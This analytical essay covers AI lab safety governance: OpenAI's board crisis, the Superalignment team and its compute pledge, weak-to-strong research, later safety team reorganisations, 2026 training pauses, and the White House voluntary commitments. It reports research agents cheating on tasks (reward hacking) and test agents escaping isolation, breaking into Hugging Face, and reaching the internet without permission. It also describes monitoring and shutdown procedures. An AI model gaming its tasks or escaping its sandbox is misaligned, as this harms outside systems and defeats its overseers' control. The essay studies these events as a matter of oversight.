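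The four directors who voted to remove Altman had reasons for secrecy. Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear". Toner testified that in April 2023 Altman had suggested D'Angelo step down over a conflict of interest that did not meet the standard the board had agreed on. Sutskever himself had once told Altman he supported removing Toner, after she published an article that he remembered as praising Anthropic. If one of the four had changed sides, the vote would have been three to three and Altman would have stayed. A long inquiry would have given him time to win that vote. But the secrecy also meant that almost nobody outside the boardroom was ready to defend the removal.

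The poor handling probably explains why the board lost so quickly. A well-prepared board might still have lost, because the employees would have had the same shares at stake and Microsoft would have had the same chips. The outcome does not depend on whether Altman deserved to go. WilmerHale found that his conduct "did not mandate removal", but the board had the power to remove him even when removal was not mandatory. If it could dismiss a chief executive only when the staff and Microsoft agreed, its real power was much smaller than its legal power. The case is stronger evidence against the design than anything at Google or Axon, because the directors had the authority the plan called for and used it.

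### The structure since 2025

In March 2024 the new board declared full confidence in Altman and returned him to the board. It also appointed three new directors, strengthened the company's conflict-of-interest policy and created an anonymous whistleblower hotline. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led a safety team together, both left OpenAI that May.

In October 2025, OpenAI finished converting its business into a more conventional for-profit company, a public benefit corporation. Directors of such a corporation must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still governs the business and can appoint and remove its directors. Taylor chairs both boards, as ABC7 News reported during the trial.

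The foundation therefore keeps the legal power to force a change of leadership, but a dismissal that drove the staff away would now also destroy much of the foundation's own wealth. Under the 2023 agreement with Microsoft, the nonprofit was to receive only 2 percent of OpenAI's profits until outside investors had been paid, according to Musk's lawyers. In 2026 it owned 22.5 percent of the company, a stake worth about $190 billion at the $852 billion valuation that Ortutay and O'Brien reported in May. Microsoft owned 23.3 percent, and employees and other investors owned the rest.

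## OpenAI's Superalignment team, 2023 to 2024

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a new research team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. The team had four years to find out how people could control superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to the work. That November, Sutskever voted with the board to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive. OpenAI closed the team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it.

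### The plan

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced the goal of solving "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". In *24* (2023), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Leike put the deadline at mid-2027. OpenAI said a solution would need evidence and arguments that convinced other researchers in machine learning and safety. The company admitted that it might not succeed.

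The team existed because the usual way of aligning models, reinforcement learning from human feedback, works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones. In this method, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model produce more of what they rate highly. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), the team's first paper, gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Human raters could not reliably judge whether such code was safe to run.

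OpenAI planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use large amounts of compute to have it work on aligning more capable systems. The company first had to align this automated researcher. During training, other AI systems would help people evaluate work too difficult for them to judge alone, an approach known as scalable oversight. The team would also study how models apply what people have taught them to tasks that people cannot check. It would then run automated searches for bad conduct and for warning signs inside the model. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods detected them.

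The plan assumed that people could check a human-level AI researcher well enough to trust it with systems they did not understand. It also assumed a large supply of chips.

### What 20 percent could mean

OpenAI's pledge left unclear whether the compute was for the new team or for alignment work more broadly. At the top of the announcement, OpenAI dedicated it to "this effort", right after introducing the team. Further down, the company dedicated it to the problem of superintelligence alignment, on which it expected many teams to work. Leike, describing the pledge on AXRP, also began with the team's effort and then rephrased it as the effort of alignment. In every version, the 20 percent applied only to compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

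The timing was just as unclear. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, an investigation for Fortune, Kahn (2024) cites a person familiar with the team who said nobody had told the team how to calculate the amount. The pledge could have meant 20 percent each year for four years, 5 percent a year, or even 1 or 2 percent in each of the first three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

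Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, each unit being a fixed amount of chip time. On one reading, safety research gets 20 units spread evenly over four years, or 5 units a year. On the more generous reading, it gets 20 units every year, four times as much. If OpenAI's total compute triples annually, both amounts shrink as a share of the total.

| Year | Total compute | Share if safety gets 5 units | Share if safety gets 20 units |
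|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5% | 20% |
| 2 | 300 | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 900 | 0.6% | 2.2% |
| 4 | 2,700 | 0.2% | 0.7% |

OpenAI would have 4,000 units of compute in total over the four years. Safety research would get 20 of them on the first reading of the pledge and 80 on the second. Anyone who took the pledge to mean a fifth of all OpenAI's compute would expect 800. OpenAI could therefore keep its word on the first reading by providing a fortieth of what that person expected.

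### Weak models teaching strong ones

The team could not experiment on superintelligence, so Burns and colleagues studied a smaller version of the problem in which a weak AI model stood in for the human supervisor. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and then trained a much stronger model on those labels, including the mistaken ones. They also separately trained the strong model on correct answers to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision.

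They measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score)

For example, if the supervisor scores 60, the student 70 and the ceiling is 80, the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

There was some reason to expect a student to beat its supervisor. A strong model may already have learned how to do a task from the text it was first trained on, so the supervisor's labels only have to show it which task to do. But it could also learn to copy the supervisor's mistakes.

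Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest trained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. They tested the models on 22 language tasks, including ethics and common-sense reasoning. Even with very weak supervisors, the students recovered more than 20 percent of the gap, and the largest students often recovered over half. On chess puzzles, students could recover more than 40 percent when the supervisor was nearly as large, but almost nothing when it was one of the smallest models.

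In the third setting, models had to predict which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer. Developers use such a model, called a reward model, to guide reinforcement learning from human feedback, so this setting was the closest to everyday alignment work. The method did worst here, with students usually recovering only about 10 percent of the gap.

The team found ways to improve some of these results. It changed the training objective to reward the student for being confident in its own answers, even where the supervisor disagreed. On the language tasks, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. A GPT-4 model with a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019, performed almost as well as GPT-3.5. The team also tried training in steps, with each model teaching a slightly larger one, much as OpenAI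 hoped to work up to superintelligence. This helped with chess, but it did little for the language tasks and nothing for reward models.

No method worked in every setting, and Burns and colleagues did not recommend any of them for use in real products. They also described two ways in which the experiment may have been too easy. Future models will probably be good at predicting how people behave, so they may imitate human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 imitated those of a small model. GPT-4 had also already seen human-level answers to tasks like these, because people wrote most of its training data, whereas nobody can supply a superhuman model with superhuman examples.

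*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* concluded that reinforcement learning from human feedback would probably work poorly on superhuman models without further advances. The paper gave the field a simple experiment and a score that anyone could use with any pair of models, including cheap ones. OpenAI also announced $10 million in *Superalignment Fast Grants* for outside research on this and related problems.

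### The end of the team

People who spoke to Kahn said Sutskever did not return to work at OpenAI after the board's defeat in November 2023 and no longer helped direct the team. They said he had been the only team member with enough influence in the company to win arguments over compute.

OpenAI set its compute budget every quarter, and researchers could request extra capacity for new projects between budgets. Kahn's sources said that executives routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati and others took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

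Sutskever and Leike both left in mid-May 2024. OpenAI told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company. Leike explained his departure on X on 17 May, writing that OpenAI's "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months. He added that "sometimes we were struggling for compute" and that the research was getting harder and harder to do.

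Altman and Greg Brockman replied that they were grateful to Leike and that OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They wanted "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing, and wrote that "empirical understanding can help inform the way forward". Kahn took this to mean more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on future ones. Holmes reported in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that the company also said it had folded the researchers into its wider research organisation so they would not work in isolation.

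There is a reasonable case for spreading safety researchers across other teams, because researchers who work alongside the people building a model can find problems earlier and try their methods on the real training system. The drawback is that they have no budget of their own, and no one in particular is responsible for the 2027 goal. Despite the headline, Holmes thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority.

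### Did OpenAI break the pledge?

Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. This does not by itself show that OpenAI broke its promise, because the pledge covered four years. If the compute was to be provided evenly, at 5 percent a year, the team was due only about 4 percent by May 2024, and even less if OpenAI meant to provide most of it in the fourth year. Kahn's sources said the team received "far less" than the pledge but gave no figure to compare with these amounts. In one version of the pledge, OpenAI also committed the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment rather than to the team, so it could argue that it has until mid-2027 to provide the rest.

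The refusals are stronger evidence than the total. A company that intended to provide the compute later might well start slowly, but it would have less reason to repeatedly turn down its flagship safety team. Chips were scarce, though, and Kahn does not say how often OpenAI refused other teams' requests. If executives were turning everyone down, the refusals would be much weaker evidence of how OpenAI ranked safety.

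Kahn's sources were anonymous, partly because they feared losing equity under OpenAI's exit agreements. Five said that the compute shortage grew worse after the fight over Altman, while another said that it had affected the team from the start. If it did begin in July 2023, it cannot have been a punishment for Sutskever's vote in November. The disagreement also makes it less likely that the sources were all repeating one agreed story. Leike supported the central complaint under his own name, although his word "sometimes" is milder than what the others described. Altman and Brockman did not dispute his point about compute in the remarks Kahn quotes, but this is weak evidence because companies often leave such details unanswered.

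Rosie Campbell, who had worked on another OpenAI safety team, testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that OpenAI had become less focused on research and more on commercial products, and that it would be hard to achieve the company's mission without the work of its safety teams (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Under cross-examination, she accepted that commercial products needed compute but said that the mission did not necessarily need it. She gave no figure for the Superalignment team's share of compute. Kahn's date of May 2024 for the team's closure is more reliable than the late 2024 date the newspaper attributes to her, because he reported the closure within days.

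### The research after 2024

Leike went to Anthropic (Fortune, 2025). Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence. According to Calcalist, he testified in 2025 that he had left OpenAI because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better. The company was worth $32 billion by then. It is secretive, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it has taken up any part of the 2023 plan.

Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, also co-wrote a direct sequel at Anthropic, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026). In that study, nine AI agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, worked on the weak-to-strong problem by proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing results with one another. This was a narrow version of the job that OpenAI had wanted an automated researcher to do.

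Two human researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23 percent of the performance gap. The agents recovered 97 percent after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. They were training small models, with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, and the score came from questions about which of two chat answers is better. When the researchers applied the best method to new subjects, it recovered 94 percent of the gap in mathematics and 47 percent in coding. The second-best method also worked in mathematics but made coding results worse.

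The agents sometimes cheated, too. On one mathematics task, an agent found that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher and had the student pick that answer. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries. They also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems Anthropic uses to train its products, and found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) attributes this partly to the limits of an early trial that tested only one idea. The result lends some support to Altman and Brockman's argument for working closely with the models a company actually builds.

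A later report from Anthropic came closer to the original ambition. The company asked Claude Sonnet 5 to correct alignment failures in an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet closed 65 percent of the gap between the early version's scores and perfect scores on a set of safety tests. The released Opus 4.8 closed 72 percent. Across the wider study, which covered ten kinds of failure, a monitoring model found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 records of the agents' work. The tests were also only a proxy for good conduct in the real world, and some failures are too rare or too new to have a test. Anthropic did not check whether the improvements would last through extensive further training.

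Other researchers have worked out some of the theory. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* found that students with much weaker supervisors often improved early in training and then got worse as they began to learn the supervisor's errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives mathematical limits on how well a student can do and traces them mainly to the quality of the weak supervisor and the choice of training objective. Like the earlier paper, it warns against training the student for too long on weak labels. *Beyond the Black Box* (January 2026), a survey of theoretical work on large language models, treats the subject as an established line of research. New methods were still appearing in July 2026, including *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*.

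### Was the plan wrong?

The team's closure is poor evidence against its research plan. OpenAI ended the work more than three years before the plan's deadline, and the first results were mixed but good enough for others to build on. Anthropic's experiments have since made an automated alignment researcher look more practical than it did in 2023, at least for problems with a clear score. Those experiments do not show that the plan would have met its deadline, and many alignment problems have no such score.

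It is also unclear whether more compute would have produced an automated researcher at OpenAI by May 2024. The first Anthropic experiment cost less than many people's annual rent, but it depended on agents that could run a research project for days, and no team had such agents in 2023. The compute shortage probably did more harm to experiments on large models. One of Kahn's sources said it had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

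The evidence best fits the view that OpenAI did not carry out its plan. Much of the fault lies in how the company set up the team, which had no power to claim chips and only one senior advocate, who was gone within five months. OpenAI could have protected the team better by stating the pledge as an amount of chip time, with a named recipient and a schedule, and by publishing how much it delivered. Executives might still have broken the pledge, but the team and the public could have checked whether they kept it.

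The work also partly moved to another company. Leike and Kirchner, who had both worked on the 2023 paper, took their knowledge of the problem to Anthropic, and the research there follows closely from what they had done before. Anthropic might have done this research without them, since the idea of using each generation of AI to align the next was older than the OpenAI team, and the 2026 paper's two lead authors had not worked on the 2023 one. OpenAI's pledge did not move with Leike and Kirchner. Anthropic had not promised them a fifth of its compute or set itself a mid-2027 deadline, and the people who had led OpenAI's effort to meet that deadline had left.

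## OpenAI's later safety teams, 2024 to 2026

After closing the Superalignment team in May 2024, OpenAI broke up two smaller teams, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that it had also disbanded Preparedness, the team that tested models for catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies disbanding it. Most members of these teams moved to other jobs in the company, so the question is whether they kept their work and authority.

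### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team worked on how prepared the company and the wider world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its leader, Miles Brundage, advised the company's executives and board. The team ended in October 2024, when he left after six years at OpenAI. Brundage wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that the teams he had run started the company's external red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave. He also credited them with driving its first system cards, public reports on a model's risks and test results.

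Brundage gave several reasons for leaving and did not rank them. He found OpenAI's limits on what he could publish too tight, although he thought some limits were reasonable and had helped write them. He wanted to be less biased than a company employee can be, and to be seen that way. He had also already told the executives and the board much of what he thought OpenAI needed to do, though he did not say whether they had listened.

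Brundage's best-known line is that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI. The Decoder's *OpenAI disbands another team focused on advanced AGI safety readiness* presented it as a comment on the team's closure, but in his post Brundage was answering a more general question. He added that OpenAI's leaders would probably agree, and that whether the company was on track to be ready in time was a different matter. He still advised most people who could work at OpenAI to do so. His account is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI closed the team because it had stopped caring about AGI readiness. His politeness is also weak evidence that it still cared, since OpenAI had offered to support his later work.

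The team's economists moved under OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, so their work had a clear new owner. The rest of the staff went to other teams, but Brundage did not specify how they would be redeployed (Fortune, 2024). One researcher who had worked on tests for dangerous capabilities left soon afterwards because there seemed to be no place at OpenAI to continue that work.

Some of the team's projects went to Mission Alignment, Josh Achiam's new team for promoting the company's stated mission. Sam Altman had announced it on 25 September 2024, and it lasted less than a year and a half. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved Mission Alignment's seven employees to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist". OpenAI confirmed the reassignments, according to Ropek's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (2026). By August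 2026 Achiam had left the company as well, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

Any project that passed from Brundage to Achiam had lost two teams and two leaders in under two years. Someone at OpenAI may still be working on it, but seven people with separate new jobs are unlikely to continue it together unless a manager makes it part of those jobs.

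### The dispute over Preparedness

The Preparedness team had the more concrete job of testing models for catastrophic risks before release. Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set up the team in 2023. OpenAI moved him to another role in 2024, as Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. In February 2026 the company hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run the team.

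In the first version of its safety framework, OpenAI publicly promised to "establish a dedicated team" that would run tests and examine the limits of what its models could do. The blogger Zvi quotes this promise in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. An outside review, *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the team as good risk management.

A later version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the Critical threshold, it also needs safeguards while still developing the model. Rules that require specified safeguards once a model reaches a specified capability are called if-then commitments. The Preparedness team could supply evidence for stopping a release, but OpenAI's leadership made the decision. Under this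 version of the framework, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

*OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations under a new vice-president role, and that its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left. According to the Financial Times, the company disbanded Preparedness at the end of that month. Senior staff in existing teams took over its subjects, with different people responsible for biological risks and for cyberattacks. Scandinaro moved to a narrower role focused on the implications of AI that improves itself.

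OpenAI described the change as part of a "streamlining" process, according to *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026). Greg Brockman, the company's president, said it would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", as quoted in CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

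On 18 August an OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Next Web added the denial to its story and admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment first. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

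Neither side disputes that senior people in existing teams are now responsible for the work. They disagree about whether those people still make up a team, but what the group is called resolves little. The denial usefully named one person to whom all the subject leaders report.

The critics' testimony is weak evidence. Jan Leike repeated to the Financial Times his 2024 complaint that OpenAI was ignoring safety in favour of "shiny products", but he had left two years earlier and worked for a competitor, so he was poorly placed to judge this reorganisation. An anonymous source described "a bubbling sense of anxiety" among staff about the company's focus. That may be accurate, but the anxiety could have been about almost any of that summer's changes. The Next Web cites a count of twelve executives who had left during the year.

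### Separate teams and embedded staff

A separate safety team has one leader who is responsible for the whole job and can compare risks across subjects. This matters because dangers combine. A model that is good at hacking is more worrying if it also evades monitoring, but two specialists in different departments might each find the risk they study acceptable. The team members' promotions do not depend on the manager whose launch they are delaying. They can also object publicly, if only by resigning. When Leike left, outsiders knew what he had been in charge of and could ask what would become of it, whereas a safety specialist who leaves a product team attracts much less notice.

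Safety staff placed inside other teams, as the Superalignment researchers were in 2024, can catch problems earlier, and they know which systems a safeguard would affect. A central team can become a place where warnings "go to be filed rather than acted on", as The Next Web put it in making the case for OpenAI's new arrangement. Its members may learn about a model only when it is nearly finished, when every objection means a delay. Many computer security departments have moved specialists into engineering teams for the same reason.

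Microsoft and Meta had broken up comparable teams in 2023. Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team, which helped designers apply the company's AI principles to products, but kept a central Office of Responsible AI to set the rules. Meta split up its Responsible AI team and moved most members into its generative AI product group. OpenAI's change is more like Meta's, since nobody appears to have lost a job. The comparison is limited because the Microsoft and Meta teams worked largely on issues such as fairness, while Preparedness worked on catastrophic risks.

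A company can have specialists inside engineering teams run the tests and build the safeguards, and still have someone who is not responsible for the launch decide whether the results are good enough. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could give that second opinion, but its advice does not bind the leadership. That weakness existed before July 2026, and putting Preparedness back together would not remove it.

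### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (OpenAI also describes the incident in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*). The company then paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. When *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the pause on 18 August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

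A second reason for caution was that OpenAI had concluded on 7 August that Astra, an unreleased model, might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It confirmed this on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, and Astra became the first model it had placed at that level.

OpenAI reported that the slowdown caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it estimated that the new monitoring took about 20 percent as much compute as the work being monitored. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, called the slowdown the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development over safety concerns. But smaller training runs and product work continued, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

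Whether the partial pause kept OpenAI's promise depends on how one reads the promise. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards and security standards, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). This could be read as requiring all work on Astra to stop, but Astra training and tests that met the new security requirements continued while many others waited. OpenAI could reply that the promise required a halt only until it had specified the standards, and that it had now done so for Astra. It also announced that it would revise the framework. It had a good reason to, since most of the document dates from 2023, when many of the risks were theoretical. Still, OpenAI should expect people to compare the two versions closely, because it is changing the rule in the same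 month that the rule first restricted its work.

A second pause followed in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training exercise gained limited access to the internet. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*, from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), reports that OpenAI's monitoring system caught this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work continued for another two and a half hours. Under the procedure OpenAI had announced in August, staff who received a top-priority alert had 30 minutes to show it was false, and were otherwise expected to pause the activity. If this alert was in that category, staff stopped the work about two hours late. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

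During that pause, the company published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants rely on safety cases. OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it could not yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft.

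OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, made safety cases part of a wider system. The company now has three stages for a model, which are research, use by its own staff, and public release, and the model must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next. OpenAI says it will stop training or hold back the release if the evidence is insufficient. The Safety Advisory Group may examine decisions at each stage, and the board committee oversees them. OpenAI can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but this would have saved little time in September if most of the delay came before the order.

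Safety cases could make embedded safety work easier to judge, because they provide a written argument that others can challenge. They also make independence more important, because a safety case adds little protection if the people who want to continue a training run both write and approve it.

### Why the order of events does not show cause

The timing of events in the summer of 2026 doesn't show whether OpenAI's new safety structure was better or worse than the old one. A critic can point out that the company broke up its catastrophe team just after a serious incident, while a defender can cite the pause in training soon after safety staff moved closer to research as evidence that the new arrangement is working.

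The break-in happened while Preparedness still existed, so the reported closure cannot have caused it. The break-in is also weak evidence against having separate safety teams. Preparedness tested models for dangerous capabilities, but the incident also involved failures of isolation and monitoring in OpenAI's research systems, which other people may have been responsible for.

The reorganisation may also have been under way before the incident. OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident on 5 July, and reports of the safety and research merger appeared on 11 July. Companies rarely plan a merger of departments that quickly. The end of Preparedness a few weeks later may have been the next step in the same plan.

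It is also hard to tell who deserves credit for the August pause, because OpenAI has not said who made the decision. OpenAI described the two-week pause in the past tense on 18 August. If the pause had ended by then, it began no later than 4 August, within days of the reported end of the team and before the formal finding about Astra. Members of the old team may have run the tests behind that finding or helped to argue for the pause, or heads of research may have decided on it without them.

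The pause is very weak evidence about which structure works better, mainly because OpenAI had strong reasons to slow down under either one. Its agents had attacked another company, its next model was approaching the highest risk level, and members of Congress were demanding answers. A company would probably have paused in those circumstances whether it had a separate safety team or embedded staff.

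It is better evidence about whether OpenAI had abandoned safety work altogether. A company that had done so would have been less likely to accept the delays, stop training again in September and publish an account of what had gone wrong. This evidence is still limited, because after the Hugging Face incident, carrying on as before would also have hurt the company. A pause over a risk that only OpenAI's staff knew about would be stronger evidence.

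### Telling absorption from abandonment

An outsider would need four facts about any safety team whose work a company claims to have absorbed. The table applies them to Preparedness.

| | Work absorbed | Work abandoned | Public information on Preparedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | One named person answers for the whole job | Each person answers for a part, or nobody does | Saachi Jain, above the subject leaders |
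| Staff | As much working time as before | The same people, mostly doing other tasks | Reassignments, but no staff numbers |
| Budget | A reserved amount of money and compute | Safety work competes for whatever is left | No figure for the former team's work |
| Power to stop a release | A named person or group can hold a model back | Managers can ignore objections | Advisers recommend and the leadership decides |

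Headcount alone would be a misleading measure of how much safety work continues after a reorganisation. Suppose a separate safety team has 30 full-time members. After a reorganisation, all 30 still work at the company and have safety in their job descriptions, but they spend 60 percent of their time on product work. The company can truthfully report that it has kept everyone, although the time spent on safety has fallen to the equivalent of 12 full-time people. To detect the drop, an outsider would need the number of full-time equivalent staff working on safety before the reorganisation and a year after it.

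The budget has to specify an amount for a named purpose, or it will be as hard to check as the 20 percent pledge to Superalignment. OpenAI's estimate for monitoring is a useful start, but monitoring models during training is different from testing how people could misuse them.

The power to stop a release is the hardest of the four to verify, because a company can grant it on paper and make sure nobody uses it. The best evidence would be a record of decisions, including how often safety staff asked for a delay, how often leadership refused, and why. OpenAI could publish this without revealing technical secrets. Staff must also feel free to use the power. This is one reason the disputed dismissal of three safety researchers in October (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026) matters to people judging the new structure.

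Clear thresholds would also help, because a right to stop dangerous models means little if managers can redefine "dangerous". *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company it covered below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies like OpenAI to have a safety policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet European and Californian rules, applies to models it has released, but only in some cases to those it uses internally. The July and September incidents both involved models OpenAI had not yet released. For those models, OpenAI's power to stop a training run depends largely on rules it wrote for itself and can change.

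## The voluntary commitments made to the White House in 2023

On 21 July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary safety commitments to President Biden's administration. These are public promises that no law enforces. Nobody has formally cancelled the commitments, but it is hard to tell which companies still consider themselves bound by them.

### What the companies promised

The text appears in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised to:

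1. test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or hacking, using both their own staff and outsiders;
2. share information about risks with governments and with one another;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run the model;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, for example through watermarks;
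6. publish reports on what new models can do, where they fall short and what people should use them for;
7. prioritise research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The first signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024.

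The companies said they intended to keep the commitments "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". In October 2023 Biden signed an executive order on AI that made some safety reporting mandatory. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the revocation did not undo the commitments, which the companies had made separately from the order.

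### Scoring the 16 companies

Wang and colleagues measured how well the companies had kept the eight commitments by turning them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on an excerpt from the original text. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own public documents showed it had met by the end of 2024. Leaks and press reports did not count. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

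The mean score was 53 percent. OpenAI did best with 83 percent, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80 percent and Google with 77. Apple came last with 13 percent, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 percent and 11 of them scored zero.

The three indicators for that commitment are whether the company keeps and uses its weights in a secure environment, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to people who need the weights for their jobs. In this table, "no" means the researchers found too little public evidence to award the point.

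| Company | Secure environment | Insider threat programme | Limited access | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | 67% |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes | 67% |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | 67% |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | 33% |
| Google | No | No | Yes | 33% |
| The other 11 | No | No | No | 0% |

Small differences in wording could determine whether a company earned a point. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, described tools for managing access, but Anthropic missed the third point because the policy did not specify that these tools restricted access to the model weights. Nvidia sells security services to its customers but got no points because it did not clearly disclose using such measures when training its own models.

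The 17 percent comes from the table, where the companies earned 8 of 48 possible points. The paper also reports an average of 23 percent for the same commitment, because its detailed results give Palantir all three points by default. As far as the researchers knew, Palantir did not develop frontier models. Its points raise the total to 11 of 48 and leave ten companies on zero. Neither figure is obviously wrong, but the average changes by six percentage points depending on how one scores a single company to which the commitment hardly applies.

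### What the scores leave out

Wang and colleagues measured what companies disclosed rather than what they did, so a company with excellent security and a company with none would both score zero if they published nothing about it. Only the sixth commitment was a promise to publish, and companies have good reason to keep some details of their security from thieves. But at least one company met each of the three indicators for model weights, so the others could probably have disclosed more without putting their weights at risk.

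High scores can mislead as well. The average for watermarking and similar measures was 92 percent, but it was 84 percent among the eight companies whose models produced audio or images. The other companies got full marks automatically. The researchers also gave credit for a constructive step even if the company did something else that undermined it. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

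The scores are even weaker evidence of whether the commitments changed anything. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they would want to do that anyway to attract customers. The search for evidence went back to the start of 2023, more than six months before the first companies signed, so companies earned some points for decisions they had already made. OpenAI got credit for a bug bounty programme it had launched that April. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69 percent and the September group 45 percent. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so the researchers suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices were already closer to the commitments.

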